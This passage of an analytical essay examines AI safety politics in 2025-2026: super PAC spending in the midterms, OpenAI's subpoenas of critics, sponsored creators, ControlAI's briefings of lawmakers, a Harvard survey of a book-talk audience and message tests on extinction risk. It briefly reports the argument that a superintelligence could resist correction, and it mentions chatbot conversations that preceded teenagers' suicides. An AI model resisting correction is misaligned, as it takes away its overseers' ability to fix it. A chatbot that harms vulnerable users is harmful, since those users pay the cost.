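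Anthropic barred the group from using its first $20 million to influence federal elections, but almost nobody knew this at first. When the company announced the gift in February 2026, newspapers assumed that it would pay for election advertisements. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* later revealed the restriction, which Anthropic disclosed only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law against political contributions by government contractors. Until then, legislators could believe that a very rich company would defend them if they voted for regulation.

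The condition also matters less than it seems to. A non-profit of this type must not make electioneering its main activity, and lawyers usually take this to mean that it must spend less than half its budget on elections. If Public First Action had only $20 million from other donors, it could spend nearly $10 million on elections. If Anthropic gave it another $20 million for public education, it could spend nearly all of the other donors' money on elections.

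Two newer groups copied Fairshake's punishments more closely. Guardrails Alliance, whose donors include AI workers and teachers' unions, campaigned against candidates Leading the Future supported. Tomorrow Together, run by Democratic strategists, attacked Republicans over AI and data centres. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) describes both groups as populists who object mainly to who controls AI, so neither is strictly an AI safety organisation.

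Estimates of each side's spending vary. Using federal filings, Gage counted $27.9 million spent by the industry's side and $44.4 million by safety and populist groups. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report, gave at least $54 million for Leading the Future and, on Public First's own figures, more than $63 million for Public First. The higher totals probably include state races and other costs that Gage left out. In both counts the safety side spent more, although it had expected to be outspent.

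### The campaign against Alex Bores

Early on, Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first major target. Bores, a New York state legislator, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a safe seat in Manhattan. He had co-written the RAISE Act, which imposes safety duties on the developers of the most powerful AI systems. The group publicly promised to spend millions to keep him out of Congress.

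The group spent more than $8.1 million. Some of its advertisements attacked Bores's former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration enforcement agency, although one of the group's donors, Joe Lonsdale, had co-founded Palantir. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores. He came second in June to Micah Lasher, whom the retiring congressman backed and who had also campaigned on AI safety.

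The group defeated Bores but did not gain an ally. Hashim and Irwin (2026) pointed out in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Lasher went on to endorse "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The campaign also angered OpenAI's staff so much that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

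Nobody can tell from this one race how many votes either side's money changed. Outside groups spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him, and he still lost. But he might have done worse without that support, or better if neither network had spent money in Manhattan.

### The results in November

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on seats its candidates were certain to win. Among competitive races, it spent the most on Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican whose Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting her, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). She lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

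Groups on opposite sides of AI regulation both spent money in at least four contests:

| Contest | For lighter regulation | For stricter regulation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against Bores | Public First, about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future, over $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D), in the primary | Public First, for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
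| Montana 1st | Leading the Future, about $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Guardrails Alliance, over $1 million against Flint | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future, over $500,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | Guardrails Alliance, against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |

Both networks claimed success. At least 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed were elected, as were 10 of the 17 that Public First backed. These rates mostly reflect which races each network chose, since a group that gives money to safe incumbents will have a high win rate whether or not its money has any effect. All 11 candidates that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together targeted in the general election lost, but most of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans.

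The results for Public First's candidates make it especially hard to argue that money decided the races. The group backed members of both parties because of their views on AI. Gage names four Democrats it supported, all of whom won, and five Republicans, four of whom lost. If the group's support had been decisive, its Democrats and Republicans should have had similar results.

Experiments also suggest that advertising rarely decides a general election. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments on American campaigns and found that contacting voters had an average effect of about zero on which candidate they chose in general elections. It sometimes worked in primaries, where voters can't simply choose their party. Super PACs therefore have most power over legislators in safe seats who fear a challenger from their own side.

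Polls conflict on how much AI mattered to voters. In the NBC exit poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Yet *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5 per cent named either as their most important issue in a New York Times/Siena poll before the election. People are much more likely to call an issue important when a pollster names it than when they have to think of one themselves. Many voters were probably also angry about electricity bills or jobs, so a candidate who won by attacking data centres did not necessarily win a mandate to prevent extinction.

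The networks wanted to influence legislation, but the elections give little evidence of whether they did. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI rules that its donors oppose. It also supported Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said in the syndicated article that members would now be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's money. But frightened legislators can still do nothing, which is enough for an industry that wants no new law. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, noted that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

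### Are election threats coercive?

The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* quotes Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry. She summed up Leading the Future's message to lawmakers as "Be afraid". Guardrails Alliance said it wanted AI industry money to become "politically toxic". By the four questions, Leading the Future and Guardrails Alliance are both applying lawful pressure in the form of threats, since no candidate is entitled to win.

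Voters have a better complaint than legislators do. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes advertisements from the two networks, one quoting Trump's praise for a Republican and another praising a Democrat for standing up to drug companies. They came from committees with names like "American Mission" and "Jobs and Democracy". A voter who saw them would not have learned that AI money paid for them or why, and so could not weigh the donors' actual reasons. That is closer to manipulation than to persuasion, even if every sentence in the advertisements is true.

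The donors were sometimes hidden too. Public First's network received millions from donors it did not have to name. Leading the Future's non-profit arm, Build American AI, can also keep its donors secret. In May the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the election regulator that Think Big and American Mission had concealed which firms made their advertisements by directing over 90 per cent of their spending to two Delaware corporations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

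### Paid creators

Some groups pay people whom an audience already trusts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, runs a media accelerator that funds people who make videos and other content about AI risk. It had supported 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month, a rate at which it would take nearly seven years to spend as much as Leading the Future spent against Bores.

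The industry does the same. In 2026 WIRED reported that Build American AI was paying influencers to praise American AI and warn about Chinese AI. The warnings are also a fear appeal, though the group's donors often accuse safety advocates of spreading panic. AI companies also hire creators to promote their products, and CNBC reported in February 2026 that some deals with Google and Microsoft were worth around half a million dollars.

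Some evidence suggests that creators can change people's political views. In a field experiment around the 2024 American election, John Marshall, Eunji Kim and colleagues encouraged several thousand young adults to follow left-leaning creators for five months. The participants' policy views moved to the left, and creators who seldom discussed politics were at least as persuasive as those who discussed it constantly. A sponsor who pays a creator who seldom discusses politics is therefore buying trust that the creator earned by talking about other subjects.

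A sponsored video about extinction is not a threat, because neither the creator nor a non-profit sponsor controls the harm, and the viewer loses nothing by closing the video. Whether it is manipulative depends mainly on what viewers would wrongly believe about it. Suppose a science teacher who has worried about AI for years accepts $10,000 to make a better film about it, and a make-up artist accepts the same sum to read out a script. If neither mentions the money, both hide a reason to doubt them, but the make-up artist also leads her followers to believe falsely that she examined the question and became alarmed. The Future of Life Institute asks creators to apply with their own projects, so its grants look more like the teacher's case. A teacher who hopes for a second grant may still avoid saying anything that would disappoint the sponsor.

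Undisclosed sponsorship of a video is manipulative, whichever side pays. Most viewers do not check each claim and rely on their sense of whether the speaker is honest and independent, and hiding the sponsor misleads them about this. It does not make the video's argument any worse, and a viewer who does check each claim loses little by not knowing who paid. Naming the sponsor in the video itself would remove most of the objection.

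American creators must disclose payments for promoting a product, but those rules generally do not cover arguments about public policy, and election rules do not require influencers to say in a post that a campaign paid them. Even when sponsorship is disclosed, a small label may not be enough. When Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans (2016) showed people a labelled sponsored article laid out like news, fewer than one in ten recognised it as advertising. A creator who says at the start "this group paid for this video, and it wants a ban" gives viewers a much better chance of discounting what follows. This also helps a safety group, because people who already suspect its motives will react badly if they discover the payment later.

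### OpenAI's subpoenas

In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small AI policy non-profit, described on X how a sheriff's deputy had come to his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner and served him with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company wanted documents to defend itself against Elon Musk, who was suing over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. Calvin said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

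TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (2025) treated OpenAI's subpoenas and David Sacks's accusation against Anthropic, made the same week, as attacks on the same movement. At least seven non-profits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, wrote that he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had only wanted to know whether Musk funded him. He said the company had asked for his group's communications with journalists, congressional offices and former employees about the restructuring.

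Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case and had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether its critics were working with a competitor. The question was reasonable, because Musk owns a rival AI company and in 2015 gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which was also subpoenaed. Encode said that Musk was not behind its work.

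The company's stated reason does not explain everything it requested. OpenAI also used the subpoena to ask Encode about SB 53, the California safety bill that Encode supported and OpenAI had reservations about. Messages with legislators about that bill have little obvious bearing on whether OpenAI broke its promises to Musk. OpenAI's best defence is that lawyers often ask for too much and negotiate afterwards. Calvin said that he sent a formal objection and that OpenAI never replied. OpenAI would probably have pursued the documents if it had badly needed them, but it might also have pursued them if it had been determined to crush a small non-profit.

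One of the critics was Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment. He wrote on X that he was possibly risking his whole career, but that "this doesn't seem great". He thought OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He did not accuse the company of breaking the law, and he did not have full knowledge of its lawyers' decisions. Still, he had more to lose than to gain by speaking out, so his doubts deserve more weight than the same words from a rival. OpenAI disbanded his team in February 2026 and made him its chief futurist.

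Unlike a march or an advertisement, a subpoena is coercive, because a court can punish people who ignore it. But everyone has a duty to give relevant evidence, so a narrow request about Musk's money would not have violated the non-profits' rights. American court rules require parties to avoid placing an undue burden on people and groups outside the case. If OpenAI used its lawsuit to make criticism expensive, it went beyond its rights and the subpoenas were a form of intimidation. The requests about SB 53 are the strongest evidence that it did, but they do not prove it, because nobody has shown that the company offered to drop a subpoena in return for silence.

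Critics of AI companies also use subpoenas. In November 2025 an investigator from San Francisco's public defender's office walked on to a stage where Sam Altman was speaking and handed him a subpoena to testify in the trial of the Stop AI members who had blocked OpenAI's doors. Altman's evidence might have been relevant, but serving him in front of an audience mainly helped to publicise the case, and Stop AI celebrated it. After the midterms, Senator Ed Markey said that technology executives would "need to plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Congress has a legitimate reason to question companies about systems it may regulate, but it would have a weaker reason to demand an executive's private messages with every politician who opposed regulation, and OpenAI's critics in particular should recognise this.

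## Blunt extinction warnings to lawmakers and a Harvard audience

Election money and subpoenas make it harder to refuse. Some advocates think the AI safety movement has neglected the cheaper approach of telling politicians plainly that AI could kill everyone and then asking for their help. In their view, campaigners have persuaded too few people because they are embarrassed by their beliefs and water them down.

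### The open letter and the one-sentence statement

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to force them to stop if they refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern AI. The signatories were worried about losing control of civilisation, propaganda and lost jobs. No leading company paused, and Musk was founding his own AI company at the time.

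The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 was 22 words long and concerned only extinction. It proposed no remedy, so people who wanted a ban could sign it alongside the heads of the companies they wanted to stop. This made it useless as a policy demand, but it was strong proof that respectable people were worried, and campaigners have been showing it to politicians ever since.

### Soares's case for courage

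Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. They say companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and so cannot choose what the systems end up pursuing. They think humanity would get only one try, because a superintelligence could resist correction.

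Three months before the book came out, Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, told other advocates to say what they believe, "loudly and often". By courage he meant naming the main problem plainly, which a person can do politely. His example of cowardice was someone who fears superintelligence but talks to officials about terrorists making bioweapons, because that sounds more respectable. He thought listeners notice shame, and are more likely to treat a belief as crazy if the speaker seems to expect them to.

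He described a dinner in late 2024 at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest of them suggested that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official answered that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping people out, perhaps starting within three years.

Soares, who was asking his readers to pre-order his book, also cited the praise it had received. He and Yudkowsky had approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. But most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. The endorsements show that a blunt book can impress eminent people outside the field, but not that it changed anyone's mind, since nobody recorded what the endorsers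 thought before they read it.

His advice has an ethical advantage whether or not it works. An advocate who believes extinction is the main danger but talks only about bioweapons is concealing her real reason for wanting a law, so the listener cannot examine or reject it. By the earlier definitions, her softened message is closer to manipulation than a frightening one from a speaker who believes it.

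### The argument over SB 1047

Soares's main example of timidity was SB 1047, a California bill that he said "more-or-less" required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The bill would have done more than that. Developers of the most expensive models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and undergo yearly audits. The state could have sued developers whose violations caused serious harm. The legislature passed a weakened version, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

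Soares had advised the drafters to say openly that AI threatened extinction and to write a law that addressed this. One of them, a friend of his, concluded from the veto that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have survived. Soares drew the opposite lesson. Senator Ted Cruz had said that regulation would put America behind China, and J. D. Vance that it would entrench the established companies. Soares took this to mean that politicians saw AI as an ordinary industry and the calls for regulation as an ordinary attempt at regulatory capture. He found their view understandable, because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports.

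Soares admitted that he and his friend could each fit the veto to their own theory. Neither Cruz nor Vance had any say over a Californian bill, and Newsom's stated objection was that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them, which a franker warning would not have answered. Newsom then signed SB 53, a milder bill from the same state senator, about three months after Soares's essay appeared. This favours the friend's theory but doesn't prove it, since Newsom may also have been swayed by Anthropic's support for the second bill and by an expert report he had received since the veto, which recommended more transparency.

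A commenter on the essay asked who would have switched from opposing SB 1047 to supporting it if it had been stronger, since the companies and investors who had lobbied against it surely would not have. Soares replied that he remembered telling the drafters that his version was less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation, though he added that this might be hindsight. Improving the public conversation is a reasonable goal for a bill, but a legislator who wants a law this year may not share it.

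### Other replies to Soares

One commenter objected to Soares's advice to treat the danger as obvious. If a speaker treats a contentious claim as obvious, listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and may not feel free to ask why anyone believes it. The commenter preferred to state the worry plainly and admit which parts were hard to accept. Soares agreed that nobody should feign certainty. Another reader noticed that his examples of courage were mostly statements about the speaker's own view, such as "I don't think humanity should be doing it", whereas his examples of cowardice pressed the listener to agree. This distinction is a good way to test whether a warning leaves room for disagreement.

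Another commenter put the risk nearer to 25 per cent and said he could not honestly tell people that the race to build AI was ridiculous and should stop, because some ways of stopping it would make things worse. He compared this demand to that of Iranian leftists who confidently called for an end to the Shah's regime and then disliked what replaced it. He could show courage in Soares's sense without sounding like Soares, by stating both his 25 per cent estimate and his doubts about stopping the race, which would be blunt enough for most audiences.

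Soares and a critic also disagreed about why officials had become more receptive. The critic attributed the change almost entirely to better AI systems. Soares answered that congressional staff had received him well as early as the summer of 2023, and that blunt advocates were responsible for much of the change since then. Either explanation would account for what he observed.

The angriest exchange was about how to treat AI developers. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, wanted advocates to call them evil and ostracise them until they quit and blew the whistle. This would be pressure, since it works by damaging employees' social standing whether or not they accept the argument. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied that he took the risk seriously, liked talking to people who disagreed with him and had pre-ordered the book, but that he drew the line at comparisons with Nazis,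 which some commenters had made. Barak is only one person, but he is the kind of person Miller hoped to influence, and the tactic made him less willing to talk.

### From cold email to public support

ControlAI has followed something like Soares's advice on a much larger scale. Gabriel Alfour (2026), who devised the group's method, explained it in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, a LessWrong post of 21 February. Policy experts had warned the group that it could not raise extinction or binding regulation with politicians, because both lay outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can discuss without seeming extreme. Alfour thought most politicians had simply never heard of the subject.

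The method works like this:

1. Staff email lawmakers they have never met, from every party, and ask for a meeting.
2. An adviser briefs each lawmaker who accepts, in person or online, on superintelligence, extinction and the laws that might prevent it. The document Alfour shows most often is the Center for AI Safety's statement.
3. The adviser asks the lawmaker to support ControlAI's own statement. Supporters' names and photographs appear on the group's website.
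4. Staff then ask supporters to speak publicly, and help them to prepare debates, amendments and bills.

Alfour's original scheme had a persuasion stage between the briefing and the action. He said ControlAI skips it, because people who learn they might die already care about staying alive.

In its early days, ControlAI ran short campaigns on other subjects, including deepfakes, to raise money. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said in the replies that the deepfake campaign had exaggerated the problem, and he suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. If Habryka was right about the purpose, ControlAI was once evasive in the way it now condemns.

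The briefings are not coercive, because a lawmaker can decline the meeting or leave without signing. The group also helps constituents write to their representatives, which is a mild and ordinary form of democratic pressure. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a 2026 assessment by lgonza and a co-author, estimated that more than 10,000 such emails in Britain had produced only 5 to 10 supporters.

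Critics have a better case when they call the briefings one-sided. From the New World's *The past and future of AI safety* complained that the Center for AI Safety had swayed lawmakers while mainstream researchers and companies had little reason to talk to them. British ministers now hear plenty from the other side. lgonza used official disclosures to count at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. But the count covers only ministers, and some backbenchers may still hear only from ControlAI.

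### The numbers, and what a signature commits a lawmaker to

By Alfour's count, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers by February 2026 and won the support of 112. By 5 May it had 125 supporters: 93 in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI's web page *Superintelligent AI* still gave the figure as "over 125" in August, so recruitment in Britain may have slowed as the group turned to other countries. By August it had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, and more than 30 Canadians supported its campaign.

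The statement that the British supporters endorse is milder than Alfour's description of the campaign. The statement begins with a report that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, and a lawmaker can sign this part without agreeing with them. Signatories do endorse the claim that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and they ask the government to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so Labour MPs who sign are asking their own party to do what they were elected on. The statement does not commit signatories to support a ban, vote for a bill or spend any time on the subject.

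Support this broad can include people with very different priorities. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean both recognising superintelligence as a threat and making "serious and significant investment" in British AI. These aims are compatible if the investment goes into limited systems, but you can't tell from a signature which one a lawmaker would give up if they conflicted.

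A commenter on Alfour's post counted 35 MPs among the supporters at the time, out of 650. He searched for what five of them had said about AI and found that one, Ben Lake, had given a speech about superintelligence. For the other four, he found either nothing or remarks about deepfakes, sexualised images and the climate effects of data centres. He would have been more impressed if several had made an AI takeover one of their main issues. Another reader distinguished "fake" political actions, like signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, like passing a law that stops people from making a lot of money. He thought information might be enough to get the first kind, but that the second would need persuasion.

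Some supporters have since held two debates in the House of Lords, both in January 2026. In March another supporter, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. The government later rejected the idea of a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

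On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes new criminal offences that could carry large fines or prison sentences. The bill relies on state coercion, as does the treaty Yudkowsky wants, but it does not involve airstrikes. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The letter is much better evidence of conviction than the original statement, because it commits its signatories to a ban that their own leaders may oppose. The government declined. Parliament scheduled the bill's next stage for 13 November, but backbenchers' bills very rarely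 become law without government support.

### No comparison group

If experts told Alfour that politicians could not associate themselves with extinction risk, over a hundred politicians have proved them wrong by doing so. His broader claim, that bluntness works better than a softer approach, would need an experiment.

ControlAI (2026), in its report on the previous year, said that about half the UK lawmakers it briefed went on to support the campaign. lgonza put the rate at 48.5 per cent among those who had not supported it before a meeting. ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings by May. Even if all of them were with lawmakers who had not yet signed, that rate would give about 78 supporters, so about 47 of the 125 supporters must have signed by email or before their briefing began. Those lawmakers evidently needed little persuading.

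The lawmakers who accepted a meeting were not typical either. ControlAI emailed all of the country's parliamentarians, and about 9 per cent of them support it. Those who thought the email was cranky probably ignored it, so they don't count as failures in the one-in-two figure.

To find out whether bluntness helps, ControlAI could randomly divide the lawmakers who agree to meet. Half would hear about extinction and half about cyberattacks and bioweapons, and both groups would get the same request at the end. If 48 per cent of the first group signed and 47 per cent of the second, bluntness would have done no harm but helped very little. If only 25 per cent of the second group signed, Soares and Alfour would have a strong case for bluntness. Asking all the lawmakers for their views before the meeting and again some months later would show whether they had changed their minds or were being polite.

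Without such a test, lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest and most efficient. The authors disclose that they belong to a volunteer community that some ControlAI staff founded. The closest comparison was Zero Hour, a climate campaign that won the support of 192 MPs and 54 peers in about five and a half years. Counting all legislators, ControlAI recruited supporters about twice as fast. Excluding the devolved legislatures, which Zero Hour's total does not include, removes about half of that lead, and both campaigns gained about 35 MPs a year. That is still a good result for roughly three parliamentary staff working on an unfamiliar issue. The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of the wording, since the campaigns differed in almost everything else.

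### The Harvard book talk

Better measurements come from an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke about his book for 13 minutes, answered questions from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for another 35, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin raised objections he had collected from colleagues, for example that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

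The researchers asked people to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The seven answers were ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent, and the researchers used the midpoint of each to calculate averages. About 180 people attended, of whom 129 answered the first survey, 113 answered the second, and 89 answered both.

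The average estimate among those 89 rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median, the estimate of the middle person, went from 50 to 70 per cent, which sounds more dramatic but is a move of one range. Most people did not move at all: 29 raised their answer, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same one. The results depended heavily on how much people said they had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
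|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing before. The 12-point rise among the fifteen near-beginners is what one would get if nine of them moved up one range in the middle of the scale, where each step counts as 20 points, and the other six did not move. Of the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down. Two is too few to mean much, and Kestin and Soares treat the drop cautiously. The experts may have had good answers to Soares, or they may have already heard his arguments.

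The audience must have included very few committed sceptics, since its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The audience's average estimate of the risk was about three times the 16.2 per cent that AI researchers gave in 2023, though the researchers, unlike the audience members, were not asked to assume that companies would go unimpeded.

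Forty people answered the first survey but not the second. Some of them may have left because they were unconvinced. If none of them changed their estimate, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

The surveys were anonymous, which reduces the pressure to agree with the speaker but doesn't remove it. Kestin and Soares found that people became more confident as well as more worried, and took this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. An audience swayed by a good speaker would probably become more confident too. The paper also gives odds of 3,734 to 1 against an even split between upward and downward moves, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but social pressure would push people in the same direction as a good argument.

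Without a control group, nobody can separate the effect of Soares's reasons from the effect of thinking about extinction for an hour and then answering the same question again. The lack of a control group matters less here than in a study lasting weeks, because little could have happened in the news during an hour's talk. For comparison, a second audience could have heard a sceptic, or read the book's argument without the speaker. A survey a month later would have shown whether the change lasted.

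Soares gave the talk, had a book to sell and helped to analyse the results. He and Kestin acknowledge most of the study's weaknesses, and they reported the unflattering result among experts. An independent researcher should still repeat the study, preferably with an audience that came to hear about something else.

### The sceptics these results cover

The briefings and the book talk both seem to work best on people who have barely considered the subject and are willing to listen for an hour, a large and important group that includes many politicians. It is doubtful that the same message gets the general public to act, as *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues while crediting ControlAI with its success among lawmakers.

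The Harvard results provide a little evidence about people who doubt that AI could overpower humanity or that it would want to. Before the talk, 38 of the 89 put the risk below 40 per cent, and afterwards 31 did. People who started with low estimates were not noticeably harder to persuade than the rest. But the question combined doubts about capability with doubts about danger, so it is impossible to tell which Soares weakened. It also set no date, so it could not measure urgency.

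We can learn little from either case about people who accept the danger but doubt the remedy. The Harvard survey had no question about a ban, and the clearest response to the British bill came from a government that opposed it. People who distrust the messengers were unlikely to accept a meeting with ControlAI or buy a ticket to an author's book talk.

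## Message tests of extinction against jobs and children

Soares wants advocates to talk about extinction more plainly, but others who share his fear think public campaigns should start with more immediate harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argued that years of prominent warnings about extinction had not produced a mass movement, and that AI still ranked low among people's concerns. When voters pay little attention to a subject, officials and lobbyists settle it among themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore advised campaigners to build public pressure around jobs and children, and to direct it towards laws that would also reduce extinction risk.

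All four of them work for organisations that run campaigns or try to influence policy. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala belong to the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described as marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. Their co-authors come from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Since all four want to reduce extinction risk, they had no obvious reason to hope that extinction messages would fail. But professional communicators may be inclined to see communication as a movement's main problem. The paper was published as a preprint, before peer review.

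### Eighteen messages in competition

On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans to learn which messages would make people sign a petition or contact their local representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages at random, and the person picked the most compelling and the least compelling. Pollsters call this maximum difference scaling. The simplest way to score a message is:

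score = (times people chose it as most compelling − times they chose it as least compelling) ÷ times it appeared

Each message appeared about 3,500 times. If people chose a message as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 500 times, it would score 0.2.

Forcing people to choose stops them from calling everything important, a common problem in surveys, but it also makes every score relative. Each question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores average about zero, and some theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act. A negative score for extinction shows that other messages beat it, not that it put anyone off.

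Messages about jobs were the most persuasive on average. Those about children came second and varied least from one message to another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People picked messages about inequality, mental health and extinction as least persuasive more often than as most persuasive, and extinction came last. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the average for its theme, which would otherwise have been zero. Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsy sentence can change the ranking, and extinction may have scored low partly because of how its messages were written.

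Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although Trippenbach and his colleagues called it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". The theme of weapons of mass destruction had a middling score, even though a weapon built with AI could kill millions of people. Voters may respond to catastrophe when it involves a familiar kind of weapon, but the researchers thought that international tensions had probably raised this score.

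Messages about jobs also have a weakness. People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely connected the threat to them with politics and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

The message test followed a Seismic Foundation survey of June 2025, with about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, but 60 per cent of respondents worried about its effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. Trippenbach and his colleagues report that around 60 per cent of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. Worry about losing control seems roughly as common as worry about jobs, although the polls used different questions and losing control need not mean extinction.

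The researchers used the survey to look for people who would be easy to mobilise. They sorted respondents into 20 groups by attitude and recommended two. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot and fear for their white-collar jobs, while "World Guardians" are older, more affluent and worried about future generations. Both groups are already more politically active than most people. Recruiting them would bring a campaign useful activists, but it would not show that messages about jobs and children can motivate people who are indifferent.

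### Why extinction might come last

Trippenbach and his colleagues offered three psychological explanations but acknowledged that they had no direct experimental evidence for any of them in the case of AI.

One explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s, reminders of death make people cling harder to what they already believe, so a book title announcing that everyone will die might lead people to dismiss the book. This is the weakest of the explanations. Richard Klein and colleagues (2022) repeated a classic experiment on the theory in 21 laboratories and found almost no effect, although defenders of the theory dispute their methods. The message test doesn't fit the theory well either, because the messages about children did well even though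 that topic also reminded people of death. In focus groups, people who talked about children kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

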